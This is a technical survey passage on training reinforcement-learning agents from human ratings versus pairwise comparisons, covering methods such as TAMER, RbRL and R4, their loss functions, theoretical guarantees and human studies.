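This agent assumed that each rating was for its latest action, which is wrong when ratings arrive late. TAMER's credit window avoids this assumption. Pausing after each move, as Cederborg and colleagues did, would also remove the problem. This experiment used neither remedy, so it doesn't show how advice compares with ratings credited to the right actions.

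Asking people for ratings, instead of waiting for them to volunteer, keeps the ratings coming but can tire them. Bignold and colleagues describe earlier work in which a learner constantly asked its teachers questions. Some teachers reported that they had turned their brain off or lost track of what they were teaching.

### Different standards for the same robot

Two attentive trainers who want the same result can still give the same behaviour very different scores. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (2025), tested how this affects a learner. They had 36 people score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a card game in which each card has a number, a shape, a colour and a fill. Three cards form a set if, for each feature, they are all the same or all different. Each board had 12 cards and exactly one set. Everyone saw the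 same scripted attempts on the same eight boards, in which the robot chose wrong cards several times before finding the set.

A wrong attempt can be nearly right in two ways. It can include cards from the correct set, and it can satisfy the rule for some of the features. Georgiou and colleagues called the first count c, from 0 to 3, and the second f, from 0 to 4, and fitted a formula to each person's scores:

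score = β₀ + β₁ × c + β₂ × f

The formula explained 84% of the variation in a typical person's scores. Nine people gave credit only for correct cards, seven only for features and 20 for both. Nearly everyone gave a correct answer full marks, but scores for failures varied widely and averaged 4.2.

The researchers then used each person's formula to score 10 million simulated attempts on smaller boards of eight cards, and trained a neural network on each set of scores. Each network had to find the set by choosing the three cards with the highest predicted score. On 1,000 new boards, the 36 networks were right 62.9% of the time on average, with a range from 3.2% to 100%. Choosing at random among the 56 possible selections would be right 1.8% of the time. People who knew more about machine learning, AI or the game did not produce significantly better networks.

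The formulas contain no random errors, so carelessness cannot explain the spread. It may arise because some scores are harder to predict than others. The feature count depends only on the three chosen cards, whereas a network has to work out the solution before it can count the correct cards. The formulas add the same amount for each extra card or feature, so they can't reproduce the jump in people's scores between a near miss and a correct answer. Networks trained on people's actual scores might have differed less.

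The result contradicts the idea that a consistent trainer with the right goal is good enough for any learner. Georgiou and colleagues did not test a remedy. One option is to use only the order of a person's ratings. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) does this with a method called R4. In that study, eight people rated clips of two simulated robots, an arm reaching for a target and a one-legged hopper, on scales they chose themselves. A participant who saw a clip worse than any before it could add a new level below the lowest.

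People used between 4 and 12 levels and spread clips across them very unevenly, sometimes putting only one clip in a level. They often gave different ratings to clips that the task's own program scored about the same. A separate reward model was trained on each person's ratings, so one person's "4" did not have to mean the same as another's. Agents trained with R4 did better than those trained with an earlier method that sorts behaviour into levels with fixed boundaries. R4 handles differences in how people space out their scores, but not differences in how they would order the same clips.

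### Wrong ratings and unreliable trainers

Some ratings are wrong for reasons that survey researchers know well, which Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues list in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*. People get tired or distracted, or misunderstand the task. Some settle for a quick answer, and a few choose the same option every time without looking. Kaufmann and colleagues found no study that had measured how much fatigue or distraction affects ratings of agents.

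Whether wrong ratings matter depends on their pattern. R4 minimises the squared difference between a clip's predicted rank, R, and its rating, c. If a clip's rating varies at random around an average of μ, the expected error is

(R − μ)² + variance of c

The variance doesn't depend on R, so the best prediction is the average rating. Suppose a distracted trainer gives a good clip 2, 2 and 0, and gives a mediocre one 1 each time. The averages are 1.33 and 1, so the method still ranks the clips correctly. It fails if a trainer's mistakes push the average for a poor clip above the average for a good one. Random slips rarely do this, but a misunderstanding of the task easily could.

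Another approach is to estimate how reliable the trainer is, which Yamagata and colleagues did by checking ratings against what the agent had learned from the environment reward. Eggers and colleagues use the environment reward more directly in a variant called Stochastic TAMER. The trainer has a score that drops whenever they praise an action that the environment reward marks as poor. If the score falls below a threshold, the agent begins to treat a random share of the praise as criticism, and that share grows if the trainer doesn't improve.

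The researchers tested a new version of TAMER in a small grid game, supplying the feedback themselves. When two-thirds of the feedback was positive, ordinary TAMER never scored above −18. The new version did better, though it did not get above 0 within ten episodes. The two versions performed identically with ideal feedback.

An agent cannot learn which praise was mistaken by reversing ratings at random. If a trainer praises every action (+1) and the agent reverses a share p of the ratings to −1, the average rating of every action is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, whether the action is right or wrong. The reversals help only by disrupting the agent's habits. The method also needs an environment reward, and an agent that has one could learn from it directly.

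Without such a reward, it may not be clear what counts as a wrong rating. Kaufmann and colleagues describe language tasks in which researchers agreed with their hired workers on only 38% of sentiment judgements and 46% of summary judgements. On a small sample, the researchers agreed with each other only 60% of the time. An algorithm that measured the workers' reliability by their agreement with the researchers would have counted a good deal of legitimate disagreement as error.

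### What simulated trainers leave out

Much of the evidence for the methods in earlier sections comes from tests with scripted trainers, which are cheap and repeatable. Kaufmann and colleagues think every method should go through such tests, but that it should be tested in other ways too.

Researchers usually simulate an imperfect trainer by reversing some of its ratings at random. These errors cancel out. If a trainer is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five ratings of the same action is right 94% of the time. But a real trainer who has misunderstood the task may get all five wrong. With C at 0.8, Advise would then calculate odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer, and further ratings from that trainer would only raise them. A simulated trainer also never gets bored, praises an object such as a bowl on a shelf, or changes how often it rates.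 *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* adds that simulations do not show the trainer's experience, such as frustration or confusion.

Simulations can also make a method look worse than it is, as the script did for Advise in Cederborg and colleagues' Pac-Man study. Kaufmann and colleagues mention an experiment on learning from comparisons in which human feedback sometimes worked better than feedback computed from the true reward. This was probably because people gave credit for progress towards the goal, which made the task easier to learn.

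Tests with people are nevertheless uncommon. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 45 studies of learning from comparisons published between 2012 and 2024. Fewer than half had tested their algorithm with anyone other than the authors. Only 41% of those included non-experts, at most about a fifth of all the studies. None described its participants in enough detail to show whom the results might apply to. The review did not cover methods that learn from ratings, but many of those have the same weakness. For example, COACH's robot and Deep COACH's Minecraft agent both learned from the researchers.

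A paper's authors are probably better trainers than most people. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), one of the authors and a group of non-experts trained the same two simulated robots, and the author's agents did better, whether they learned from ratings or from comparisons. Kharyal and colleagues found a smaller gap between simulated ratings and those of their eight participants, whose agents did only slightly worse. But seven of the eight had a background in computing, including three in reinforcement learning, and all eight had read a description of good and bad behaviour.

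## Learning a reward function from ratings of whole clips

TAMER, Advise and COACH apply each rating to one action or to a few recent ones. This is hard to do with a walking robot that adjusts several joints many times a second, because no single adjustment is good or bad by itself. But a person can easily say whether two seconds of walking looked good.

Some newer methods learn from ratings of that kind. They fit a reward model to the ratings and then train the agent with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the model's output in place of an environment reward. The process usually repeats four steps:

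1. The agent acts, and the program records its behaviour.
2. The trainer rates some clips from the recording.
3. The program adjusts the reward model until the clips' predicted returns fit the ratings.
4. The agent learns from the predicted rewards.

The reward model gives a number, r̂(s, a), for taking action a in state s. A clip's predicted return is the sum of these numbers over the clip, usually with later ones discounted. The trainer rates only the whole clip, so each step's contribution to the rating must be inferred from many clips. If clips that contain a left turn mostly get bad ratings and similar clips without one don't, the predicted reward for turning left falls.

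A reward model also lets an agent learn from much more experience than people rate. In one simulated test in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, the agent trained for 4 million steps with 1,000 ratings of 50-step clips. The rated clips made up at most 1.25% of its experience, and the reward model scored the rest.

### Fitting returns to levels

A predicted return can be any number, while a rating is one of a few levels. The method introduced in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, RbRL for short, connects the two by dividing the range of returns into intervals, one for each level. It first rescales the predicted returns, R̂, so that the lowest among the rated clips becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

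R̃ = (R̂ − lowest R̂) / (highest R̂ − lowest R̂)

The boundaries between the intervals depend on how often the trainer used each level. Suppose the trainer has rated nine clips: three very bad, two bad, two good and two very good. The reward model's rescaled returns for these clips, in order, are

0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1

The lowest interval must contain three clips, so the first boundary lies halfway between the third and fourth returns, at 0.25. The next two intervals must contain two clips each, which puts the other boundaries at 0.5 and 0.75. The four intervals happen to be equally wide. A stricter trainer who rated seven of the nine clips very bad would raise the first boundary to 0.75.

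This procedure matches only the number of clips at each level. The clip with a return of 0.6 falls in the "good" interval, but the trainer may have rated it bad. RbRL therefore calculates how likely each rating is, given the predicted return. If level i has the lower boundary B(i) and the upper boundary B(i+1), then

P(level i) ∝ e^[−k × (R̃ − B(i)) × (R̃ − B(i+1))]

The designer sets the constant k according to how noisy the ratings are. If the return lies inside an interval, one of the two brackets is positive and the other negative, so the exponent is positive. The exponent is negative if the return lies outside the interval. With k = 30, the clip with a return of 0.6 gives the following results.

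| Level | Interval | Exponent | Probability | Loss if the trainer chose this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very bad | 0 to 0.25 | −6.3 | 0.00 | 7.0 |
| bad | 0.25 to 0.5 | −1.05 | 0.17 | 1.8 |
| good | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| very good | 0.75 to 1 | −1.8 | 0.08 | 2.5 |

The loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the level the trainer chose. The program adjusts the reward model to reduce the total loss over all rated clips. If the trainer rated this clip bad, the adjustment lowers its predicted return and the predicted rewards for its steps. A smaller k makes the model less confident. The probability of "good" would be 0.46 at k = 10 and 0.99 at k = 100.

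One test of the method was to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip, a task with no suitable environment reward. Six people who had never seen the simulator spent 30 minutes rating clips of one to two seconds as either good or bad. The best of the resulting agents learned to flip, although the researchers judged this only by watching videos.

Wu, White and colleagues (2025) object in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* that cross-entropy ignores the order of the levels, such as the fact that a rating of 3 is closer to 4 than to 1. This is true of cross-entropy in general, but the objection is weaker here because all the probabilities depend on a single predicted return. In the table, a clip predicted to be good has a loss of 1.8 if the trainer called it bad and 7.0 if the trainer called it very bad.

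To address this, they convert each rating into a target number on a logarithmic scale and add a second loss, the squared difference between the predicted return and this target. The program learns how much weight to give each loss. With 2,000 simulated ratings per run, the combination consistently beat RbRL on six simulated control tasks. But the conversion formula fixes the distances between the levels in advance, just as scoring five levels from 1 to 5 does.

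### When most clips are bad

An untrained agent behaves badly almost all the time, so most early ratings fall into the lowest level. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* lists this imbalance as a limitation. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain why it causes problems in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*. A reward model normally trains on small random batches of clips, and their version rescales the returns and sets the boundaries within each batch. If 95% of the ratings are "bad", a random batch of 16 clips has a 44% chance of containing only bad clips. The best of them still gets a return of 1, and the batch provides no information about where "good" should begin. The reward model then tends to predict the most common level for every clip.

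Luu and colleagues make sure that every batch contains clips from every level, and they give more weight to ratings from rare levels. They also replace cross-entropy with the absolute difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual rating, which adds up to

2 × (1 − P(the level chosen))

This loss cannot exceed 2, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit. If a careless trainer rates the example clip "very bad" instead of "good", the cross-entropy rises about 25-fold, to 7.0. The absolute loss rises only from 0.5 to 2.0, so a single mistaken rating has less influence.

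On three tasks with a simulated robot arm, all these changes improved on the original RbRL, and the new loss helped most. The results come from three runs per task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an AI model that can interpret images, provided the ratings. People may make different mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show how much the changes would help with human ratings.

### Ranking one clip from each level

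R4, which Kharyal and colleagues introduced in 2026, doesn't need boundaries. To train the reward model, it draws one clip at random from each level and ranks the clips by predicted return, starting from 0 for the lowest. The levels are also numbered from 0. The loss is the average squared difference between a clip's rank and its level.

Suppose the program draws four clips, rated very bad, bad, good and very good.

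| Predicted returns | Ranks | Levels | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 5, 9 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
| 2, 5, 4, 9 | 0, 2, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | (0 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5 |
| 9, 2, 4, 5 | 3, 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | (9 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 3 |

Swapping two neighbouring clips produces a small loss, and ranking the worst clip first produces a large one. The distances between the returns don't affect the loss, so returns of 2, 4, 4.1 and 900 would also have a loss of 0.

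Ordinary ranks are difficult to learn from because a small change in the reward model usually leaves every rank the same, so the ranks don't show whether the change was an improvement. R4 uses a published sorting method that produces "soft" ranks, which change smoothly as the returns change. For returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, for example, it might give 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5 instead of 1, 0 and 2. Less smoothing brings the soft ranks closer to the exact ones. The program repeats the draw 64 times for each update because a single draw would give a very noisy signal.

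R4 draws one clip from each level, so rare levels count as much as common ones. This sampling is a built-in version of Luu and colleagues' balanced batches. R4 also lets the trainer add or merge levels during training, which RbRL can't easily do.

The two methods treat clips with the same rating differently. Suppose a trainer rates two clips good and their true rescaled returns are 0.55 and 0.70. Both returns lie within the "good" interval from 0.5 to 0.75, but if the reward model predicts them exactly, RbRL's loss is still 0.42 for each clip. If it instead predicts 0.625, the middle of the interval, for both, the loss falls to 0.27. RbRL therefore trains the model to remove a real difference between the clips. The same formula pulls the predicted returns of clips rated very bad towards 0 and those of clips rated very good towards 1.

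As a result, the reward function that describes what the trainer really wants may not have the lowest loss in RbRL. Kharyal and colleagues prove this with a similar example. R4 only requires each good clip to have a higher return than every bad clip and a lower return than every very good clip, so the reward model can leave the two clips at 0.55 and 0.70.

### What the guarantee covers

Kharyal and colleagues prove a stronger result about R4, under three assumptions:

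- The trainer has a fixed reward function, and each level corresponds to a range of returns under it. The ratings contain no mistakes.
- The reward model is flexible enough to represent the trainer's reward function.
- The sorting method gives the exact ranks.

A reward function agrees with the ratings if it gives every clip a higher return than any clip rated at a lower level. By the theorem, the functions with the lowest loss in R4 are exactly those that agree with the ratings. The set of lowest-loss functions is "complete" because it includes every function that agrees with the ratings, and "minimal" because it includes no others.

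If a reward function agrees with the ratings, it ranks the clips correctly in every draw, so the loss is 0. Conversely, if the loss is 0 for every possible draw, the reward function must correctly order every pair of clips from different levels, because each such pair appears in some draw.

A second theorem relaxes the third assumption. With n levels, where n is more than two, the result still holds if no soft rank is wrong by more than some amount ε, as long as

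ε < (√(2n) − 2) / (n − 2)

and the definition of a solution allows a loss of up to ε². For four levels the limit is about 0.41.

The assumption about mistakes is the hardest to meet. Random mistakes may do little harm, because R4 then fits each clip's average rating. But if a trainer rates right turns as good at first and as bad later, as COACH assumes trainers do, there is no single reward function for R4 to learn.

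Even with perfect ratings, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the task, because many reward functions can fit the same ratings and some of them teach the wrong behaviour. If all clips have the same length, adding 2 points to the reward for every step raises every return by the same amount and leaves the ranks unchanged. R4 therefore can't distinguish between a function that gives the robot −1 for an ordinary move and one that gives it +1. If a run ends when the robot docks, the second function could teach it to keep driving instead, much like the loops of praise in far-sighted versions of TAMER. RbRL has the same problem, because rescaling the returns removes any constant added to all of them. The problem disappears in tasks where every episode has the same length, and using clips of different lengths reduces it.

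### Tests with simulated ratings

Kharyal and colleagues first compared R4 with RbRL in an offline test, in which each reward model learned from a fixed set of clips. A program rated the clips by environment reward, using four or six levels with an equal number of clips at each. A new agent then trained on the learned rewards, and the researchers measured its performance by the environment reward. They ran each combination five times.

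| Task | R4, final score | RbRL, final score | p, final score | p, whole learning curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm reaching for a target | −19.9 | −39.1 | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Balancing a double pendulum | 9,212 | 8,486 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| Running on two legs | 3,638 | 1,746 | 0.067 | 0.015 |

R4 had the better average in every comparison, and in each task the difference was significant (p < 0.05) on one of the two measures. The rating levels were balanced, so RbRL's difficulty with uneven ratings can't explain its lower scores.

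Another experiment on the pendulum task simulated rating mistakes by moving a share of the ratings up or down by one level. R4 with 80% of the ratings altered did about as well as RbRL with 10%. The errors were equally likely to go in either direction, which is the kind of error R4 handles best in theory.

In the online test, agents received new ratings as they learned. The test included PEBBLE, SURF and QPA, three methods that learn from comparisons. The table shows average final scores on six simulated tasks.

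| Task | R4 | RbRL | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

R4 had the highest average in five of the six tasks, but the differences are less certain than Kharyal and colleagues suggest. They report that R4 learned significantly faster than every other method in three tasks, but at their threshold of 0.0125, the p-values in their appendix support this only for the humanoid. They also report significantly higher final scores in four tasks. The p-values for these scores are consistent with about 50 observations per method, but each method had only five runs, so the test seems to have treated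 several episodes from the same run as independent. This makes differences look more reliable than they are. In the walking task, for example, the reported p-value for R4's lead over QPA is 0.005, but it would be about 0.4 with one observation per run and the same spread of scores.

The simulated trainer was also unusually precise. For the walking task, it sorted the first 40 clips into 16 levels and later clips into 10, without mistakes. Each of these ratings contains far more information than one comparison. However, the methods all received the same number of ratings or comparisons, and a person has to watch two clips to make a comparison.

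Another test measured how similarly the learned rewards and the environment reward rank the same behaviour, on a scale from −1 to 1. R4's rankings were the closest to the environment reward's for the walker (0.72) and the humanoid (0.63). For the running cheetah, R4 scored 0.60, while the three methods based on comparisons scored 0.81 to 0.88. R4's agents still ran better, so a reward model that ranks behaviour more accurately doesn't always produce a better agent.

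### Eight people with their own scales

Kharyal and colleagues also compared the two methods on the human ratings described earlier, from eight people who chose their own scales. Seven of them rated the arm, using 6.2 levels on average, and six rated the hopper, using 6.6. They could replay a clip, or skip it if they were unsure.

Clips of the arm lasted 50 steps. Clips of the hopper lasted up to 200 steps because people could not judge its behaviour properly from 50. Participants rated 159 clips of the arm or 115 of the hopper, and the researchers used 100 randomly chosen ratings from each person per task. They trained five reward models for each person with each method, and then one agent for each model.

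| Task | People | R4, final score | RbRL, final score | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 7 | −27.7 | −44.6 | 0.005 |
| Hopper | 6 | 1,410 | 724 | 0.006 |

This is better evidence for R4 than the simulated tests, because the ratings were uneven and differed between people, which causes trouble in practice. Some levels had only one clip, so RbRL's boundaries depended heavily on individual ratings. However, the study involved few people and did not include a method that learns from comparisons.

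Participants did not find the work demanding. Their average workload was 2.05 on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high), measured with a standard survey that covers mental effort, hurry and frustration, among other things. They rated their own success at 4.9 out of 7. The researchers added the survey partway through the study, and the first three participants never filled it in, so the figures come from at most five people. The session took about an hour, so the results are little evidence of how people would feel after a day of rating.

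### One good-or-bad label per episode

Longer clips mean fewer ratings, and in the extreme case the trainer gives a single "good" or "bad" at the end of each episode. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, prove that an agent can still learn from such labels if they follow a particular pattern. A list of d numbers, φ, describes the episode, and an unknown list of weights, w, describes what the trainer cares about. The probability of a "good" is then

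P(good) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w · φ

An episode with z = 0 has an even chance of a "good" label. At z = 2 the chance is 88%, and at z = −2 it is 12%. The trainer therefore makes mistakes mostly on borderline episodes.

The agent's aim is to collect as many "good" labels as possible. Its regret is the total shortfall compared with the best possible policy, counted in expected "good" labels. After N episodes, with high probability, the regret of Chatterji and colleagues' algorithm is at most about

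C × √N

where C depends on the task but not, apart from logarithmic factors, on N. Dividing by N gives an average shortfall of C / √N per episode, which shrinks towards 0. To halve it, the agent needs four times as many episodes.

The result shows that learning is possible, but gives no useful estimate of how long learning takes. One term in C is roughly d³ × √d. The most direct description of an episode has one number for every combination of state, action and step. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, d is 400 and this term is about 1.3 billion. The bound on the average shortfall then stays above 1, the largest shortfall possible, until the agent has completed more than 10^18 episodes. Learning may be much faster in practice, since the bound covers the worst case.

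The algorithm may also be impossible to run on a realistic task, because the best policy can depend on everything that has happened in the episode so far. Suppose that near the end of an episode, the agent can choose between a safe action that adds 1 to z and a risky one that adds 4 or subtracts 2 with equal probability, so that both add 1 on average.

| z so far | P(good) after the safe action | P(good) after the risky action |
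|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| −5 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

An agent that has done well should play safe, and one that has done badly should take risks, even if both are now in the same state. Chatterji and colleagues also present a version that is practical to compute under extra assumptions about the task. Its regret over N episodes grows as N^(2/3), so halving the average regret per episode takes eight times as many episodes.

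A numerical score is easier to learn from than a label. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, assume that the agent receives the sum of its rewards, plus random noise, at the end of each episode. Each episode gives one equation, in which the score is the sum of the unknown rewards for each action in each state, each multiplied by the number of times the agent took that action there. With enough episodes, the agent can estimate the rewards by least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data. The regret again grows with the square root of the number of episodes.

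Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, ask whether it helps to divide each episode into m clips of equal length and rate each of them. For numerical scores, it makes almost no difference. The agent gets more scores, but each one covers less of the episode, and the two effects cancel out. For good-or-bad labels, the number of clips matters enormously. In this version of the problem, the agent tries to maximise its return, and the label for each clip depends on the clip's total reward in the same way as on z above. The bound on regret contains the factor

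e^(H × r / 2m)

where H is the number of steps in an episode and r is the largest possible reward for one step. With 100 steps and r at 0.5, the factor is about 72 billion for one label per episode, 12 for ten labels and 3.5 for twenty. Du and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor of nearly this size in the worst case. In their simulations with these values of H and r, regret rose explosively as the number of labels per episode fell from 20 to 1.

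Labels carry little information when the total reward, z, is far from 0. If z rises from 0 to 1, the chance of a "good" label rises from 50% to 73%, which the agent can detect from fairly few labels. If z rises from 9 to 10, the chance only rises from 99.988% to 99.995%. Longer clips can have totals farther from 0, so more of them fall in the range where almost every label is the same.

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to tasks with too many states to list, provided that a known set of features describes each state and action. The exponential factor remains. The paper also covers algorithms that choose where to divide each episode, for which clips of equal length gave the best bound.

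These results assume that the trainer's standard never changes, so a clip with a total reward of 0 always has an even chance of being called good. In the worst case in Du and colleagues' proof, which uses this assumption, the agent has to choose between an excellent option and a slightly worse one, and the trainer calls nearly every clip good whichever it picks. A trainer who became stricter as the agent improved would call more of the slightly worse clips bad, and the labels would become informative again. But the algorithm would also have to estimate how the standard was changing, because it would misread the labels if it assumed a fixed one.

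## Rating one behaviour versus comparing two

A trainer whose standards have changed can still say which of two clips is better. Many researchers therefore ask for comparisons instead of ratings, and comparisons are now the more common way to train a reward model. Switching to comparisons changes only the question the trainer answers and the loss function.

### What each kind of feedback can express

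Most methods that learn from comparisons use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It converts the difference between two predicted returns into the probability that the trainer will choose clip A over clip B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R̂(B) − R̂(A)))

If the predicted returns are 3 for clip A and 1 for clip B, the model gives the trainer an 88% chance of choosing A. The program adjusts the reward model to make the trainer's actual choices more probable. Returns of −97 and −99 would also give 88%, because only the difference counts, so comparisons can't show whether two clips are both excellent or both terrible.

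A rating does contain that information. RbRL loses it when it rescales the returns, but the designer can still see from the ratings how close the agent is to what the trainer wants.

*Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* gives further arguments for ratings. A comparison shows which of two clips is better, but not by how much. If the trainer must pick a winner, comparing two equally good clips gives no useful information, whereas rating both "good" shows that they are similar and that both are good. A trainer can also encourage the agent to explore by giving a high rating to a clip that reaches a rare situation.

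Ratings are an efficient way to separate good behaviour from bad, but comparisons are better for choosing among clips of similar quality, such as the good ones. Suppose a trainer watches ten clips of the robot and rates five good and five bad. Those ten ratings place every good clip above every bad one, which orders 25 of the 45 possible pairs. Splitting the clips into five pairs and comparing each pair would order only those five. However, two-level ratings can't order the remaining 20 pairs, while comparisons can rank all ten clips, although this may take 22 comparisons. These counts are right only if the trainer applies the same standard to all ten clips, which critics of ratings doubt.

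### Thirty minutes with each method

*Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* directly compares the two methods in a study of 20 people who had no experience of the simulated robots. Seven trained a cheetah to run, seven trained a swimmer and six trained a hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips, with the two tasks in random order and a ten-minute break between them. The rating scale had only two levels, so the study doesn't show how a finer scale would have done.

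Participants gave an average of 14.03 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. Each comparison covers two clips, so they viewed more clips per minute when comparing (17.4) than when rating. For the cheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips were often very similar.

The paper reports that ratings trained the cheetah and the swimmer at least as well as comparisons did. One cheetah trained on ratings failed, with a final reward below −10, while all the others ended above zero and usually above 20. The researchers then averaged only the top three participants for each task, and by this measure ratings did consistently better than comparisons. They chose the measure after seeing the results, and it leaves out four of the seven people in each group, including the one whose ratings trained the failed cheetah. With groups this small, one person can change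 the average considerably.

One author also trained both robots and got better results with ratings, but did only one run per method and had a stake in the outcome. The hopper also learned to flip from comparisons, but the researchers thought the best flip learned from ratings looked more like what they wanted.

Ratings had a clearer advantage in the questionnaire. Participants found comparisons more demanding and discouraging, and felt they had done the task better with ratings. Yet they liked the two methods equally, and one person preferred comparisons because they were more challenging. Overall, the study provides stronger evidence that two-level ratings are quick and easy to give than that agents learn more from them.

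### Ratings and comparisons of translations

In machine translation, the program's "behaviour" is a translated sentence, which a person can rate alone or compare with another version. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested both methods with students fluent in German and English. One group rated 800 translations on a five-point scale from very bad to very good. Another group compared the same translations in 400 pairs and could answer "no preference". A quarter of the material appeared twice, to test whether people would give the same answer again.

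The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

| Measure | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 16 | 14 |
| Agreement between people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Agreement after adjusting for each person's use of the scale | 0.28 | no such adjustment |
| Agreement after also dropping inconsistent people | 0.51 (8 people left) | 0.39 (5 people left) |
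| Agreement with one's own earlier answers | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Ease of the task, from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy) | 4.8 | 5.7 |

People were more consistent with themselves when comparing two behaviours than when rating one, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites figures of 0.51 and 0.39 to argue that ratings are more reliable. Those figures describe only the eight and five people left after filtering. Among all participants, the two kinds of feedback were about equally reliable.

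Raters struggled to weigh one type of error against another, and to score a long sentence with a single serious mistake. Those who compared two translations struggled when they were similar or similarly bad.

Ratings were more useful for learning than comparisons. Kreutzer and colleagues trained a reward model on each kind of feedback and measured how well it ranked new translations by the amount of editing they needed. The rank correlation was 0.22 for ratings and 0.13 for comparisons. They then used each reward model to improve a translation system that scored 27.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. Ratings raised the score to 28.1 and comparisons to 27.8.

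Human reliability probably doesn't explain this gap. When a program supplied the feedback instead of people, the scores were almost the same, at 28.2 and 27.8. The same translations also produced twice as many ratings as comparisons, so the reward model had more examples to learn from.

Comparisons had no general advantage in a larger simulation either. For *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) generated six kinds of feedback, including comparisons and ratings from 1 to 10, on ten simulated robot and driving tasks. Across the tasks, other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons. The best results generally came from descriptions, which assign a reward to a whole group of similar states and actions. Reward models trained on either ratings or comparisons became clearly less accurate when the researchers added errors to the feedback.

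No people took part. The program sorted clips into ten intervals of equal width, so apart from random errors, a 7 always meant the same thing. The experiment therefore can't show how much comparisons help when a trainer's scale is unstable.

### The calibration problem

A rating scale is well calibrated if each level means the same thing for every clip. Human ratings may not meet this standard, since one person's 3 may be another's 5, and the same person may become stricter as the agent improves. Ratings also depend on what the trainer saw beforehand. MacGlashan and colleagues found that people rated the same step differently when it was taken by dogs with different histories.

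Suppose a rating is the sum of a clip's quality and the trainer's leniency at the time. A clip of quality 1 gets a 3 when leniency is 2. Later, a better clip of quality 2 gets a 2 because leniency has dropped to 0. A reward model trained on these ratings learns to score the worse clip higher. If the trainer compares the clips side by side, leniency is the same for both and cancels out.

Differences between raters are the easiest to correct. Kreutzer and colleagues subtracted each person's average from their ratings and divided the result by their standard deviation. A strict rater's 1, 2 and 3 then become the same as a generous rater's 3, 4 and 5. This raised agreement from 0.23 to 0.28, a statistically significant increase. The adjustment works only if everyone has rated similar material, and it doesn't help if a person's standards change partway through.

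The designer can also help trainers use the scale consistently. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents an interface that displays four episodes the trainer has already scored. Two have predicted returns close to that of the new episode, and the other two contain the most similar movements. The trainer can correct the old scores or skip an episode that is hard to judge. Each rating is in effect partly a comparison, but the trainer still gives a score on an absolute scale.

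### Turning scores into comparisons

Liu and colleagues then convert the 0-to-10 scores into comparisons in which the episode with the higher score is preferred. The reward model learns from these pairs using the Bradley-Terry formula. Each new score can be paired with every earlier one, so 300 scores produce up to 44,850 comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because one mistaken score affects 299 of them.

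To limit the damage, the method expresses each comparison as a probability instead of a certainty. If the scores differ by D, the probability assigned to the higher-scored episode is

1 − 1 / (2 × (D + 2)²)

With the constant of 2 that Liu and colleagues used in all their experiments, the probability never falls below 0.875, so the method treats even a tiny difference in scores as fairly strong evidence. A difference of half a point gives 0.92, and five points gives 0.99. Liu and colleagues say that the probability approaches 0.5 when the scores are similar, but it does not with this constant.

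They tested the method mainly with scripted teachers, on two walking or running robots and two robot-arm tasks. It performed at least as well as PEBBLE, which learns from comparisons, with fewer than a third as many judgements. A person giving scores might still have to watch about as much footage, because one score covered an episode of up to 300 steps, the same length as three comparisons of two 50-step clips each.

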